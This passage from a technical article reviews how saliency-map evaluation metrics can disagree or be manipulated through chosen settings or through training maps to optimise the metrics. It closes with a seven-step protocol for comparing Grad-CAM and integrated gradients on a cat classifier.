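Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For simple one-feature models with random coefficients, they proved that under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested whether maps revealed the effect of shifting one feature by up to 10% of its range. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better than SHAP and integrated gradients on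 tabular data, but all five were close to guessing on images. This may be an unusually hard test for images, because shifting one pixel slightly hardly changes most networks' scores.

These results are about saliency methods, and they don't show that a metric is wrong or that metrics have to disagree. Sarpong and Commey summarise them as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That summary is too broad, because gradients, for example, can reliably show whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. The theorem also doesn't cover removal down to the baseline, and the value of 0.4 in models 1 and 2 is exactly the effect of that removal.

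*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different theorem, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The theorem relies on there being comparably good models that rank the features differently. Its worked cases are tree ensembles and a form of linear regression, so it has little direct bearing on a metric that scores maps of one fixed image classifier.

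Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model many times. Removal metrics already query the model repeatedly, once for each altered image. A developer who only wants to know whether a classifier depends on the litter box can edit the box out of some photographs and run the classifier again, without a saliency map or a metric.

### Choosing settings after seeing the results

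If several claims are legitimate, an evaluator can usually find a reason for choosing any one metric, including the one that favours a preferred method. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 360 metrics and sorted them into 41 groups, but even five could give a misleading result. If two methods are equally good and the winner on each of five unrelated metrics is random, a given method has a 97% chance of winning at least once.

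An evaluator can also keep the metric and change its settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would make a chosen saliency method look better than its rivals. They used a deletion-style metric, scored by the area under the curve, and allowed only choices common in the literature. They combined three sizes for the groups of pixels removed at each step, three fills (blur and two kinds of noise), and the option of normalising the maps, which makes 18 combinations.

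They compared LRP, the gradient and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model. On MNIST, changing the fill from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. The table shows their results on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. Lower values are better.

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common defaults | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
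| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the settings change their scale. Any of the three methods can rank first, depending on the settings, but the gradient and Kernel SHAP have such similar scores in the last two rows that their order there may be due to chance.

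The search was less successful on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, where the gradient stayed first whichever method the settings were meant to favour. On ImageNet, however, its lead over the runner-up shrank from 3.8 points to 0.45.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. On ImageNet, the gradient had the best score with the default settings and in all three manipulated comparisons, but the worst average rank across all combinations, so those four comparisons alone would have been misleading.

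Averaging over settings makes it harder to exploit one convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a bad choice could make manipulation easier. The average also gives a poor fill the same weight as a good one, and it can't correct a bias that all the settings share.

### Training maps to score well

Standard metrics with fixed settings would limit selective reporting, but they would also give developers a fixed target. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to produce saliency maps that optimize deletion and insertion scores. Both metrics sort pixels by relevance, and ordinary gradient training fails because the sorted order changes in jumps. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation in which each region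 belongs partly to the removed set. Training can then adjust the map gradually to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

A network trained this way might exploit weaknesses of the classifier, so Schinagl and colleagues removed regions instead of single pixels during training, randomly varied the size and position of the regions, and penalised isolated peaks in the map. An optional step adjusts the network further for each new image. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer on ImageNet, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. MDA is an earlier method that optimises the metrics separately for each image, and TIS makes its maps by removing sets of tokens.

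| Saliency method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 |
| AHA, adjusted for each image | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 |

AHA's good scores on new images show that it learned something general about how this classifier responds to removal. They aren't independent evidence that its maps are more faithful, because it was trained to optimize those scores. MDA does well on insertion but has the second-worst Average Drop of the methods compared. That doesn't show that its maps are poor, because Average Drop is one of the least trustworthy metrics.

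Schinagl and colleagues say that deletion and insertion are proxy measures with known shortcomings, and report that AHA also did well on ROAD and on a test of overlap with object outlines. But ROAD is another removal metric, and the overlap test measures plausibility.

They also present AHA's close fit to object boundaries as an advantage. The network that draws the maps contains DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, so the sharp outlines may come partly from DINOv3 rather than the classifier. One could check this by training AHA on a classifier known to rely on the background and seeing whether the maps still outline the object. Zhang and McMillan's test, which switches off the features behind the original prediction, could also show whether AHA's insertion scores depend on those features.

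### A protocol for comparing saliency methods

The steps below combine published recommendations with a few additions, which are marked. Suppose a developer wants to choose between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients for finding background objects that a cat classifier wrongly relies on.

1. **State the claim and the use.** Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting what an evaluation takes the explanation to claim, and why. The developer plans to change the training photographs wherever a map highlights a background object. The relevant claim is that removing the highlighted object by itself would lower the "cat" score.

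2. **Choose metrics that test the claim.** This follows from the same argument. The developer could correlate each patch's relevance with the fall in the score when only that patch goes. Insertion and the pointing game test other claims. As an addition, the evaluator should not judge a method by a metric that the method was built to optimise.

3. **Fix the settings in advance.** Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the assumptions behind each attribution, such as its baseline. Writing down the metric's settings before seeing any scores is an addition, prompted by the results of Wickstrøm and colleagues. The settings include the fill value, patch size, number of steps, treatment of negative relevance, choice of logit or probability, and selection of images.

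4. **Include control maps.** Tomsett and colleagues used random orders and an edge detector, Stassin and colleagues added a blob in the centre, and Poppi and colleagues tested a map that is white almost everywhere. A useful addition is the mirror image of each real map, which keeps the map's smoothness and range of values but moves the relevance. It works best when the important objects are away from the centre.

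5. **Report more than the average.** Following Tomsett and colleagues, the evaluator should show how scores vary between images, give Krippendorff's alpha with and without the controls, and report the correlations between metrics. Reversing scores where necessary so that higher is always better, as Vandersmissen and Oramas do, avoids confusion about the signs. For two methods, the share of images on which each one wins is easier to understand than alpha, and reporting it is an addition.

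6. **Repeat the comparison with other fills and networks.** Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods over a range of settings and showing the results for each dataset. Tomsett and colleagues advise people to run the checks on their own model and data, and Duan and colleagues found that rankings often change with the network. As an addition, the evaluator should publish the ranking for every setting, because an average can hide a reversal.

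7. **Say when the evidence doesn't support a ranking.** This step is an addition. The developer should not name a winner if the order of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients reverses between equally reasonable fills, or if the difference between their averages is within its margin of error. If the mirrored maps score as well as the real ones, the metric isn't detecting where the relevance lies, and its ranking should not count. In the comparison by Wickstrøm and colleagues, LRP had an average rank score of 0.29 over all datasets and Kernel SHAP had 0.31, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31, which is too close to call. Even a clear lead on average justifies only a choice of default method, so the developer should test an important finding directly by editing the object out of the photograph.
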